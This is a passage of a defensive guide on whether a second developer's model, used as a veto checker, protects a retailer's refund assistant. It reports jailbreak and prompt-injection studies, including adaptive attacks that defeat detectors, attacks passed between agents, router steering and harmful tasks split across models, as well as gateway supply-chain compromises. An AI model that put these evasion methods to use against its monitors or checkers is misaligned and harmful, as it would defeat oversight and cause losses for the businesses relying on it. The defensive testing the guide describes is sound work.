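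A high number of blocked attacks can make a safeguard look more useful than it is. In a repeat of the study on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna, a classifier blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Nearly all of those attacks would have failed anyway, so the pattern of breaches was almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965).

For a panel, the equivalent control is to send the same emails to model A alone. If B flags 120 of 200 hostile emails but A would have ignored 118 of those, B has prevented two breaches, though a supplier could truthfully advertise a 60% block rate.

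### Attacking the same model twice

When the researchers attacked Vicuna twice without safeguards, the two runs did not breach exactly the same requests. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62 over three pairs, ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. Runs can differ because the attacker's search involves chance, the grader is inconsistent, and the model's responses vary. When the researchers sent identical prompts again, 6.3% of responses changed, even with settings meant to remove randomness.

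This gives a baseline for the behaviour overlap between safeguards. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs were above 0.62, and by at most 0.026, which is much less than the spread within the baseline. The researchers therefore found no evidence that any pair of safeguards overlapped more than a pair of runs against no defence, although the correlations alone would suggest many shared weaknesses. This does not mean the safeguards were independent. Most of them did nothing, so each attack was in effect an attack on Vicuna.

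The baseline also helps testers interpret the correlation between two developers' models. Suppose the retailer's testers run separate searches against A and B and find a correlation of 0.6. If two searches against A alone correlate at 0.62, B is about as similar to A as A is to itself, even though testers might expect identical models to score 1. A correlation of 0.2 against the same baseline would be good evidence that the models differ.

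Two runs are not enough to set the baseline. On Llama 2, the first two runs correlated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that, which seemed to confirm the result on Vicuna. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, so a few changed outcomes could shift the correlation a lot. This problem would be worse with strong commercial models.

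### Allowing for requests that are easy to obtain

Two defences can fail on the same requests because those requests are easy to get past any defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a statistical model to the Vicuna test results and found that the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

They corrected for this by using the success rate against bare Vicuna as a measure of how easy each request was. The usual formula for such a correction is

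corrected correlation = (r_AB − r_AD × r_BD) ÷ √((1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_BD²))

where *r_AB* is the correlation between the two defences' breaches, and *r_AD* and *r_BD* are their correlations with ease. If the defences correlate at 0.585 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with ease, the corrected value is 0.19. In the study, the average for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

The correction helps the retailer choose a remedy, but it does not change the retailer's exposure, because easy refunds lose money too. If both models approve the same forbidden refunds only because some kinds of refund are easy to obtain, replacing B with another model will probably achieve little. The retailer would do better to block those kinds in ordinary software. If a large correlation remains after the correction, replacing B is worth trying.

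### Checking the judge

A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. When given the same prompt twice, it changed its verdict on whether there had been a breach 4.7% of the time. It also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, 167 of which a second grader, from another developer, classed as breaches. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by seven to nine percentage points for most of the safeguards.

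One of the two researchers also labelled 618 responses, most of which the grader had found difficult, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher counted 494 breaches, while the automated graders counted 402. These labels are the opinion of one person who was not independent of the study, but using them in place of the grader's verdicts did not change the conclusion about the pairs.

A judge's errors matter more for a panel than for one model. If the judge independently misses one breach in ten on each model, it will record both breaches only 81% of the time, so a true joint failure rate of 6% will appear as 4.9%. An attack can also deceive an automated judge, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

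The retailer can avoid most of this trouble because its payment records show whether a refund went out. A company that runs a chatbot has no such record and should have people check a sample of responses, including those the grader declined to judge.

### A worked example with 200 attacks

Suppose the retailer collects 200 hostile emails and sends each one unchanged to both models, with the product's own instructions and tools in place. These invented results show what the test can reveal.

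| | B breached | B not breached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breached | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| A not breached | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of 200 attack emails, 30 (15%) succeed against A and 20 (10%) succeed against B. Twelve succeed against both, so the transfer rate is 40% from A to B (12 of 30) and 60% from B to A (12 of 20). The joint failure rate is 6% (12 of 200). If the failures were independent, it would be 1.5%, or three emails.

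All these figures are imprecise because there were so few joint breaches. The 95% interval for the joint failure rate runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. The transfer rates are based on 30 and 20 emails, and their intervals are 25–58% and 39–78%. Halving the width of each interval would require about four times as many emails.

The retailer's best single model is B, with a failure rate of 10%. A veto panel lowers the rate to 6%, so adding A yields a gain of four percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 7.7), corresponding to the eight emails that succeeded against B but not A. The gain would be nine points if measured from A's rate, but the retailer could get five of those by using B alone.

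A veto panel can never do worse than its stronger member on replayed attacks, so a positive gain does not show that the second developer matters. A fairer test compares the panel with running B twice. If 13 of the 20 emails that got past B succeed again on a second run, the repeated check has a rate of 6.5%. The panel lets through 12 emails, too small a difference to justify a second supplier. If 19 of the 20 succeeded again, the case for adding A would be much stronger.

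#### Choosing the attacks

The testers need to send each model every email tried on the other, including those that failed. If they replay only the 30 emails that beat A, they will miss the eight that beat B alone, and they cannot calculate B's contribution or the transfer rate from B to A. The missing counts can be large. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, built prompts against one model and tried them on others. Prompts from several methods succeeded more often on another model than on the one they were built for. The highest average success rate after transfer was about 43%.

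The collection should also contain several kinds of attack, including some developed against each model. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack method succeeded 100% of the time against Llama 3, 44% against Claude Sonnet 4, 9% against GPT-4o and 2% against Llama 2. A team that tested with only this method would conclude that GPT-4o was a much stronger partner than Claude Sonnet 4, but another method might reverse that order.

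If the 200 emails are variations on 20 basic ideas, they carry less information than 200 unrelated ones, and the intervals above are too narrow. One solution is to resample whole groups of related emails when calculating the interval.

Smaller tests can rarely tell candidates apart. Maloyan used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error was 12 to 14 percentage points, and he calculated that a test this size could reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. Most plausible partners will differ by less than that.

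Transfer rates are also hard to estimate for strong models. If attacks succeed against a model 0.5% of the time, 200 emails will produce about one breach, which is too few for an estimate. The testers would need to add emails already known to beat the model, but the joint failure rate would then apply to that enriched collection, not to the email the retailer normally receives.

#### Using repeated attempts

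Sending each email several times gives more information from a small collection. If one email succeeds against A in three of five attempts and against B in two of five, and the models' random variation is independent, the chance that it succeeds against both is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Averaging this product over all 200 emails gives the joint failure rate for a single attempt.

At a 24% success rate per attempt, an attacker who sends the email five times succeeds at least once 75% of the time. An average over the whole collection would hide this, because most emails never work and a few work often.

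It makes sense to run most of the repeats on emails with uncertain outcomes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released software for this called optstop, which continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

### Attacking the assembled system

After measuring the safeguards separately, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six combinations as complete systems. They also used the separate tests to predict each combination's result, by counting the requests on which the attacker had succeeded against every member. The table gives the results on Vicuna, each from 300 attempts.

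| Combination | Breached when attacked as a whole | Predicted from separate tests | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Two text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two classifiers | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| One classifier and the system prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| One text filter and the aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

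The separate tests underestimated the attacker's success rate in every combination where the comparison could reveal a difference. With six safeguards on Llama 2, the attacker also succeeded more often than predicted, 6.3% of the time rather than 1.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between members, which separate tests cannot detect, but chance alone may explain it for the pairs. The prediction counts a request as protected if either of two separate searches failed on it, even by bad luck. Two runs against bare Vicuna, each with a 74% success rate and with a correlation of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The method would therefore show about seven points of protection for a system with no safeguards, which is similar to the gaps of 6.7 to 8.7 points for the four pairs.

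Whichever explanation is right, a team that tests each model separately and counts only the attacks that got the same thing from both models will overestimate how well its panel resists attacks.

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. However, every pair contained at least one safeguard that had little or no effect on the attack by itself, so the result cannot show whether two useful safeguards would complement each other. The researchers did not attack a pair that included the guard model. The result is also no evidence that two developers' models that each stop most attacks would fail in the same way.

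The six safeguards together had a breach rate of 57%, compared with 65% for the strongest one alone. That is less than half the improvement expected from the separate tests. On Llama 2, the six together did no better than the strongest one alone, which had a breach rate of 5.3%.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

A fixed collection of 200 emails represents an attacker who copies what others have written. An adaptive attacker can do far better.

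Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on extra instructions had let through as little as 1% of a standard collection of attacks, but failed more than 95% of the time against an adaptive search. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

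Four of the 12 defences were detectors, which inspect what another model reads or writes, much like a checker in cross-checking. For three of them, attacks got past both the detector and the model behind it more than 90% of the time. For the fourth, the rate was 71%. The researchers say that combining several detectors did not solve the problem either, but they give no separate rate for the combinations. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

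These results do not show how well a panel of two strong models would resist attack. Most of the detectors were small classifiers trained on known attacks, and these may share more weaknesses than two large models with separate safety training. The automated attacker also received each detector's confidence score, which a customer emailing the retailer would never see.

Hiding a defence's design gave only limited protection. One of the 12 defences runs the model twice, once with the real request and once with a harmless substitute, and compares the actions. The automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without information about this design and 95% of the time with it. Keeping a panel's composition secret may therefore slow an attacker down, but testers should assume that attackers will learn it.

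Automated attacks are also weaker than human ones. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 participants in a competition together succeeded in all of them. A company that runs only automated tests will probably miss some breaches.

The results of automated tests also depend on how much guidance the tests are given. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a random search for universal jailbreaks with one guided by experts. The guided search found about ten times as many in the two models where it found any. The paper counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Neither search found one in the latest Claude and GPT models, though such jailbreaks may still exist.

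A defence that stops one kind of adaptive attacker may not stop another. In the Vicuna tests, the guard model let through only 3% of the first attacker's attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a second attacker, a language model that reads the target's replies and rewrites its prompts. It succeeded against the guard 19% of the time with about one thirtieth as many prompts, but it did much worse than the first attacker against every other safeguard. A company that had tested with only one of these attackers would have misjudged how well its best safeguard worked.

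### Whether a second model raises the attacker's effort

The worked example gives a simple estimate of how much harder a panel is to beat. An attacker who sends fresh emails at random from the same population would need an average of ten to beat B, since 10% of them work. To beat both models at a joint failure rate of 6%, the attacker would need about 17. The effort rises by a factor of

1 ÷ transfer rate from the stronger model to the weaker one

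which here is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.7. Independent failures would raise it by a factor of 6.7. In the 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, 44–81% of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models, which corresponds to a factor of between 1.2 and 2.3.

Real attackers learn from their failures, so the factor could be smaller or larger. Someone who has found an email that works against B can try to change the parts that fail against A and keep the rest. Progress may be slow if changes that help against one model keep making the email fail against the other.

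The combined system is also easier to attack if attackers can tell which model stopped them. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards by breaking one stage at a time. If an attacker can solve each stage separately, the total effort is the sum of the effort for each stage, not the product. The retailer should therefore send the same reply, after the same delay, whichever model blocked the request. This is easy to do, though Nasr and colleagues found that people succeeded even with limited feedback.

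There is little direct evidence. The six safeguards on Vicuna reduced the breach rate by seven percentage points when the attacker had a similar search budget, but this does not show how much effort an attacker would need to succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources to test whether defences could be broken at all. Maloyan's published attack algorithm searches against one target model at a time, so the 19.3% success rate against his committee of seven models should not be taken as the rate for an attacker who optimises against the whole committee. None of these studies timed skilled attackers against a panel of models from two developers.

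The choice of model may matter more than the number of models, judging by the timings for single systems in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That is about 40 times as long, whereas adding a second model might roughly double the effort an attack takes. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on hours of expert work and the other on numbers of emails. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence and to companies' efforts to find and fix weaknesses. It found hardly any relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks.

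The protection may also be narrow. Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have less reason to build special defences against improper refunds at an online shop, so the retailer should not assume that a jailbreak would take five hours.

AISI points out that a less capable checker may let an exchange through if the attacker uses a language or encoding that only the main model understands. An organisation that chooses a small checker from another developer to save money should include such messages in its test.

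To measure the effort itself, the retailer could give three teams of similar skill 40 hours each, with one attacking A, one attacking B and one attacking the panel. It would record how long each team takes to obtain its first forbidden refund and how many different emails work. The team attacking the panel should know both models and start with the emails that have already beaten B. If the first breach takes 6 hours on B and 7 on the panel, the second model adds little protection against a skilled attacker, even if it stopped many of the replayed emails. With only one team on each target, differences in skill could explain a gap of that size, so the teams should swap targets and repeat the exercise.

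If the third team finds nothing, the result to report is "no breach in 40 hours". Alotaibi and Ahmed reported the result for their seven safeguards on Llama 2 this way, after all 300 attempts failed. Those 300 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2% for further attempts of the same kind, and they are much weaker evidence about a different attacker.

### When to retest

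A new version of either model needs a new test, even if its developer describes it as safer. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, xAI's Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biological misuse that the guided search had found in Grok 4.3. In every other area, it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. An organisation that checked only biological requests would have seen an improvement, but one that used Grok for something else might have become more exposed.

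The retailer should lock the exact model versions where the developers allow it, so that an update cannot change the panel without notice. It also needs to retest the whole panel even when only one member changes. In the study of seven safeguards, the same aggregator, given the same prompts, reduced breaches on Vicuna but not on Llama 2. Changing the order of the components, the instructions, the tools or the rule for what counts as an objection can also change how well a safeguard works.

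New methods of attack are another reason to test again. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Replaying the old 200 emails would not show whether a system can withstand such a technique, so the testers need fresh attacks. Davies expects attackers to keep becoming more sophisticated as defences improve, so even an unaltered system will need new tests from time to time.

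Replaying a fixed collection of emails is still a useful quick check after each update, provided the retailer compares the results email by email. Suppose joint breaches rise from 12 to 15 because five emails now succeed and two no longer do. If the update had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. If 13 emails now succeeded and three no longer did, joint breaches would rise to 22, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. In the second case, the retailer should hold back the update and run the adaptive test again.

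## Checking what attack surface the second developer adds

Attackers can target the software that connects the models and the customer data that the second company receives. Replaying hostile emails tests only how well models A and B resist those emails, so it doesn't show whether the software is secure or what happens to the data.

### Gateways that hold every key

Many organisations reach several developers' models through a gateway, which offers one interface to all of them. The gateway holds an access key for each developer and handles every request and answer. An attacker who controls it can read all the traffic, use the keys at the organisation's expense and forge answers. The attacker could then send a veto panel two forged approvals for a forbidden refund, however different the two models are.

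Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, twice in 2026. In March they published versions containing malware on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The malware collected passwords and keys from computers that installed it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays a count of 46,996 over 46 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute.

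The stolen data is a better guide to the number of victims than download counts, which are inflated because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco.

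LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). Attackers got through it in October, and *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of how. In May, LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token with owner-level access to all the company's code. That token led to two engineers' tokens and to other internal systems, where the attacker looked mainly for keys to developers' models.

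A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could trigger a release and any other could approve it. The attacker triggered the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Requiring two engineers gave no protection because both tokens traced back to a single theft. A panel of two models that both answer through one gateway has a similar weakness.

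The October malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud logins. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, so the evidence of theft is much stronger than the evidence of what victims lost.

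An unexpected bill may be the first visible sign of a stolen key. The retailer can compare each developer's usage records with its own count of emails. If the retailer sent 1,000,000 emails to B and B's developer charged it for 1,050,000 calls, either the retailer's software repeated some calls or someone else is using the key. A spending limit on each key caps the loss in the meantime.

### Pinning versions and delaying updates

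An organisation can avoid many malicious releases by waiting before it installs new versions. In October, the bad package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and the Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of LiteLLM, were available for just over two and a half hours. Anyone who waited a day would have avoided both the March and October attacks. PyPI suggests waiting, for example, three days and using a lock file, which records the exact version and a checksum of every package. It estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the latest version automatically.

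The retailer might also install the gateway unintentionally, as a dependency of another package. Willison reports that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them allowed a version containing the March malware. A lock file therefore has to cover every package the system installs, including indirect dependencies.

Staying on an old version is also risky. LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 as the clean replacement after the March attack, but that version had a flaw in the code that checks access keys, which LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.7. Version 1.84.0 fixed another flaw that, under certain conditions, let outsiders reach management functions without logging in. An organisation that locked its gateway at 1.83.0 and stopped checking for updates would have kept both flaws. PyPI advises pairing the delay with a vulnerability scanner so that security fixes don't have to wait.

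With only two developers, the retailer may not need a gateway, because it could write a small program that sends requests directly to each one. Using the developers' own client packages would bring back some of the risk, because attackers can compromise those too, as they did with Mistral's Python package in May 2026. LiteLLM avoided that attack because it sends web requests to Mistral without using the package, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

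Removing the gateway does not help much if both keys remain on one computer, where malware can steal both. If the two connections run on separate machines, each with only its own key, an attacker who breaks into one cannot forge the other model's answer. The program that compares the answers is still a shared point of failure, but it can be short and does not need to hold either key.

### When one model stops answering

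Most gateway failures involve no attacker, but they can still switch off a protection. LiteLLM reports that for about three hours in February 2026, it rejected every request to a newly added Anthropic model from customers whose access rules covered all of Anthropic's models at once, because its list of permitted models had not updated properly. Models already on the list kept working, so a panel that had just switched to the new model would have lost that member while the other still answered.

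The retailer has to decide in advance what its software does when B doesn't answer. If it pays on A's approval alone, B's veto disappears during every outage, and an attacker who notices can send a jailbreak that works only on A. Treating a missing answer as an objection avoids this, but refunds then wait until B returns or a member of staff decides. The retailer can test the rule by disconnecting B and submitting a refund that A would approve. If the money goes out, the software is relying on A alone.

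Gateways can also change what a model receives. In July, LiteLLM began moving some instructions to a different part of the request for customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The answers were still correct, and customers noticed only because their daily spending doubled or tripled. A change like this could also affect whether a model follows its instructions or a hostile email, though LiteLLM reported no such effect. The retailer should run its attack tests through the gateway it will use, because tests that call the models directly would miss these changes.

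### Attackers who influence the router

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues showed in *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) that adding text to a request could make routers that read its content send it to the more expensive model. Someone attacking the refund assistant would instead want the request to go to the weaker model, and added text could presumably cause that too.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a related attack on a system of six cooperating agents. Hostile instructions made the coordinating agent give work to an unsuitable agent in 32% of 50 attempts (95% interval about 21% to 46%). For example, it sent a task that needed compliance checks to an agent without them.

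To see what this could mean for the retailer, suppose its router sends refund requests to Claude Opus 4.5 and simple questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that attacks succeed against them 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, as in the 2026 injection competition. If attackers can divert 32% of their emails to Gemini, and the diversion doesn't otherwise affect the attack, their success rate is

0.32 × 8.5% + 0.68 × 0.5% ≈ 3.1%.

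This is about six times the rate for Opus alone. But if Gemini has no permission to issue refunds, the diverted attacks cannot succeed, and the rate falls to about 0.3%.

To look for diverted emails, the retailer can record which model handled each one and compare that with what happened to the order. Refund requests that repeatedly reach the model meant for simple questions suggest that the router is unreliable or that someone is steering it. A router is harder to steer if it relies on facts the customer can't edit, such as the order's value or delivery date.

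### Messages from one model to another

If model A summarises emails for model B and a hostile email compromises A, the summary can contain instructions for B, and B may be more likely to follow them than instructions from a customer. The published transfer rates do not cover this, because researchers sent the same text directly to each model.

Paul and Nandy measured attacks of this kind on a group of agents that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the work, and the others retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The attacker could control material that at least one agent read, such as a document or database record, but not the agents themselves. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its role, for example by leaking data or skipping a compliance check.

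The researchers ran the system on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They tried 14 kinds of attack on each, with 50 texts per kind, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. The reported rates are therefore higher than a typical model's. The rates also don't cover a system whose agents used different developers' models, so the experiment shows how attacks can spread between agents, but not whether mixing developers slows them down.

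The first row of the table gives the results with written instructions as the agents' only protection. The next four rows give the results with each defence added separately.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters around each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
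| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy state that the four defences together lowered the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the category rates in their table by the number of attacks in each gives about 3.2%, and they do not explain the difference. Either figure is a large improvement, but the researchers had refined their attack texts against the written instructions, not against the new defences. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may do better.

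A digital signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but a breached agent can still sign a harmful message. The retailer therefore can't rely on signatures alone to stop a breached A from misleading B. In the experiment, the signed messages also carried a record of where their content originated, which may account for some of the fall from 31% to 2.8%.

A simpler protection is to restrict what A can send B. A could send only an order number, an amount and one of ten permitted refund reasons, and ordinary software could reject anything else. A breached A could still send a false amount or reason, but it could not send B instructions. B, or a program, would then check the three values against the order record.

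An attack can spread between models that share a prompt even if they exchange no messages. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied simulated household robots controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A single call to the model contained every robot's observations and chose all their actions, so hostile text in one robot's observations could affect the others. Using a separate call for each robot made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The experiment used one model and repeated each attack condition only five times, so it can't reliably predict how often the attack would succeed on other systems. But it suggests that A and B should not read each other's notes from a shared memory unless the task requires it.

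The retailer can test whether text from customers can pass through A to B by putting a harmless instruction in an email, telling any model that reads it to include a particular made-up word in everything it writes. If the word appears in B's output when B read only A's summary, customer text can reach B. A better-written instruction might still get through even if the word never appears.

### Tasks split across models

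An attacker can also combine models that are each working as intended. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that several models can complete, part by part, a task that one of them would refuse as a whole. Nagaraja and colleagues report that other researchers have since proposed an attack that divides a harmful prompt among a network of agents.

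A product that offers several models adds little to this danger if the misuser can open an account with each developer anyway. But it makes misuse harder for the developers to notice, because each sees only some of the requests. The organisation that runs the product may be the only one with a record of them all, so it needs to review each user's requests to all the models together.

The refund assistant has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the rules allow a refund of up to €40 per order, and A and B each keep their own count. A customer could then get €40 from A and another €40 from B for the same order, €80 in total, without either model exceeding its limit. The payment software should enforce the limit for each order, whichever model requests the refund.

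### More copies of customer data and more updates

If a veto panel reads the original emails, both developers receive all of the retailer's million monthly emails, making two million copies. Splitting the traffic evenly makes only one million, but both companies still hold customer data. A hosted gateway adds a third company. If each company had an independent 1% chance of leaking data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 1% with one company to about 2% with two and 3% with three. EU data protection law also requires the retailer to have a contract with each company that handles personal data on its behalf (a "processor").

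Logs can also hold copies of access keys and customer details. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some custom safety checks could cause its gateway to log access keys in readable form. Administrators could see the keys in spending records, and so could anyone with access to certain monitoring tools. The company listed the duration as unknown. An organisation that adds such a check should therefore search the resulting logs for keys and customer details, starting with test requests that contain made-up values that are easy to find.

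The most direct way to limit exposure is to send less data. If B only checks proposed refunds, it may need the amount, the delivery date and the retailer's rules, but not the customer's name or full email. The retailer can also add fictional customers to the data, with a different email address for each company. A message to one of those addresses would suggest which company's copy had leaked, though many leaks would never lead to such a message.

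The retailer also has more changes to track. If each developer updates its model four times a year, the retailer has eight occasions to retest the panel instead of four, and gateway updates add many more. LiteLLM went from version 1.81 in January 2026 to 1.107 in October, or nearly three versions a month. Model updates can also cause gateway faults, as the blocked Anthropic model did. If the retailer records the model versions, instructions and gateway version behind each refund, it can tell which change preceded a rise in losses.

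### Which models may issue refunds

The permission to issue refunds matters more than the number of models that read the email. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding against A and a 3% chance against B, attempts are independent, and attackers can reach whichever model they prefer.

| Permission | Chance per attempt | Chance of a breach in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Only A can issue refunds | 1% | 63% |
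| A and B can each issue refunds | 3% | 95% |
| A can issue refunds and B can only block them | at most 1% | at most 63% |

When either model can issue refunds, the system is only as secure as B, the weaker model. Making A stronger would not help against attackers who can reach B. Refusal fallback gives each attack a second chance, and it also creates this situation if the second model needs refund permission to finish what the first refused. An organisation should count every model that can take actions, including any it uses only during outages.

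A checker that can only block refunds adds less risk, because an email that compromises only the checker can't cause a forbidden refund. A compromised checker can still block refunds that customers are owed or reveal data it has read, so it should not be able to access other customers' records or send messages outside the system.

The 1% limit in the table holds only if B's answer cannot influence A. Suppose B returns a paragraph explaining each objection, and A reads it before trying again. A breached B could then cause A to issue a different refund, even though B has no permission of its own. Restricting B's output to "allow" or "block", perhaps with one of a few fixed codes, prevents this.

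Written instructions are not enough to withhold a permission, because a jailbreak can make a model ignore them. Paul and Nandy enforced each agent's permissions in the infrastructure, so even a fully breached agent could not use tools outside its role. This stopped every observed attempt to gain extra permissions, but only lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 34%. A model can still misuse the tools it is allowed to use. In the poisoned-skill study, the same model ran far more malicious code in one agent than in another, which shows that the software around a model can matter a great deal.

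For the refund assistant, a small payment service could hold the only credential that can move money. It would accept requests from A, require B's approval, and check for itself that the order exists, that the amount is within the limit and that nobody has already refunded it. Neither the gateway nor B would have the credential, so an attacker who took over either one could not issue a refund directly. The retailer can test this without a jailbreak by sending the payment service a refund request from B's account. The service should reject the request even if the refund would be legitimate.

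## Counting costs and false refusals against other defences

A second model that can only block refunds still costs money for every email it reads, and it will block some refunds that the retailer should have paid. Other defences may stop the same attacks for less.

### What the developers charge

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose each of the retailer's million monthly emails takes 3,000 input tokens, including the instructions and order record, and 500 output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The monthly charge, with tokens counted in millions, is

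3,000 × $4 + 500 × $20 = $22,000.

xAI's *grok-4.6* lists that model at $2 and $6, and Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that its successor costs the same per token. Running Grok 4.7 on every email would therefore cost $9,000. A checker that reads both the email and the answer (3,500 tokens) and returns a 20-token verdict would cost $7,120.

| Arrangement | Monthly charge |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | $22,000 |
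| Even routing between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | $15,500 |
| Refusal fallback to Grok 4.7, if Opus refuses 2% of emails | $22,180 |
| Veto panel of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | $31,000 |
| Opus 5.5 run twice | $44,000 |
| Opus 5.5 with Grok 4.7 as checker | $29,120 |
| Opus 5.5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 as checker | $22,360 |

The last row uses Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October for high-volume work such as classification. Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* lists its price as $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the average saving at only about 75%, perhaps because the new model uses more tokens for the same work. Even if it used two and a half times as many tokens, the checker would cost $900, about an eighth of the charge for Grok. The saving comes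 from using a small model, so a small model from another developer might save a similar amount.

The output estimates are the least certain. Adi (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, points out that Opus 5 reasons before answering by default and that Anthropic charges for the reasoning as output. If Opus 5.5 wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per email, the bill would rise by $10,000. According to Digital Matters, Grok 4.7 writes far more than Grok 4.6, which roughly doubles the cost per task at its highest reasoning setting. If xAI also charges for reasoning as output, a Grok checker that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before its short verdict would cost $10,120 instead of $7,120.

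Models also split text into tokens differently. All Things How, a technology site, reports that Opus 4.7 could split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than Opus 4.6. The retailer should run a few hundred real emails through each model and use the actual charges to estimate the total cost.

Caching can lower the bill. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store input for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it. If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens are instructions that never change, reusing them would reduce the charge for Opus from $22,000 to about $14,500. Grok 4.6 would cost $6,000 at its cached rate of $0.50 per million tokens. A panel that reuses its instructions would cost less than Opus alone without caching, provided the instructions are long enough for both services to store.

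The retailer can save much more by consulting the second model only when model A proposes a refund, since otherwise there is no refund to veto. If 5% of emails lead to a proposed refund, the second model would read 50,000 emails a month, which would cost $450 with Grok or $1,100 with a second run of Opus. This protects against forbidden refunds as well as consulting both models on every email, but it doesn't check model A's other replies for harms such as revealing a customer's address.

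### Delays, outages and testing

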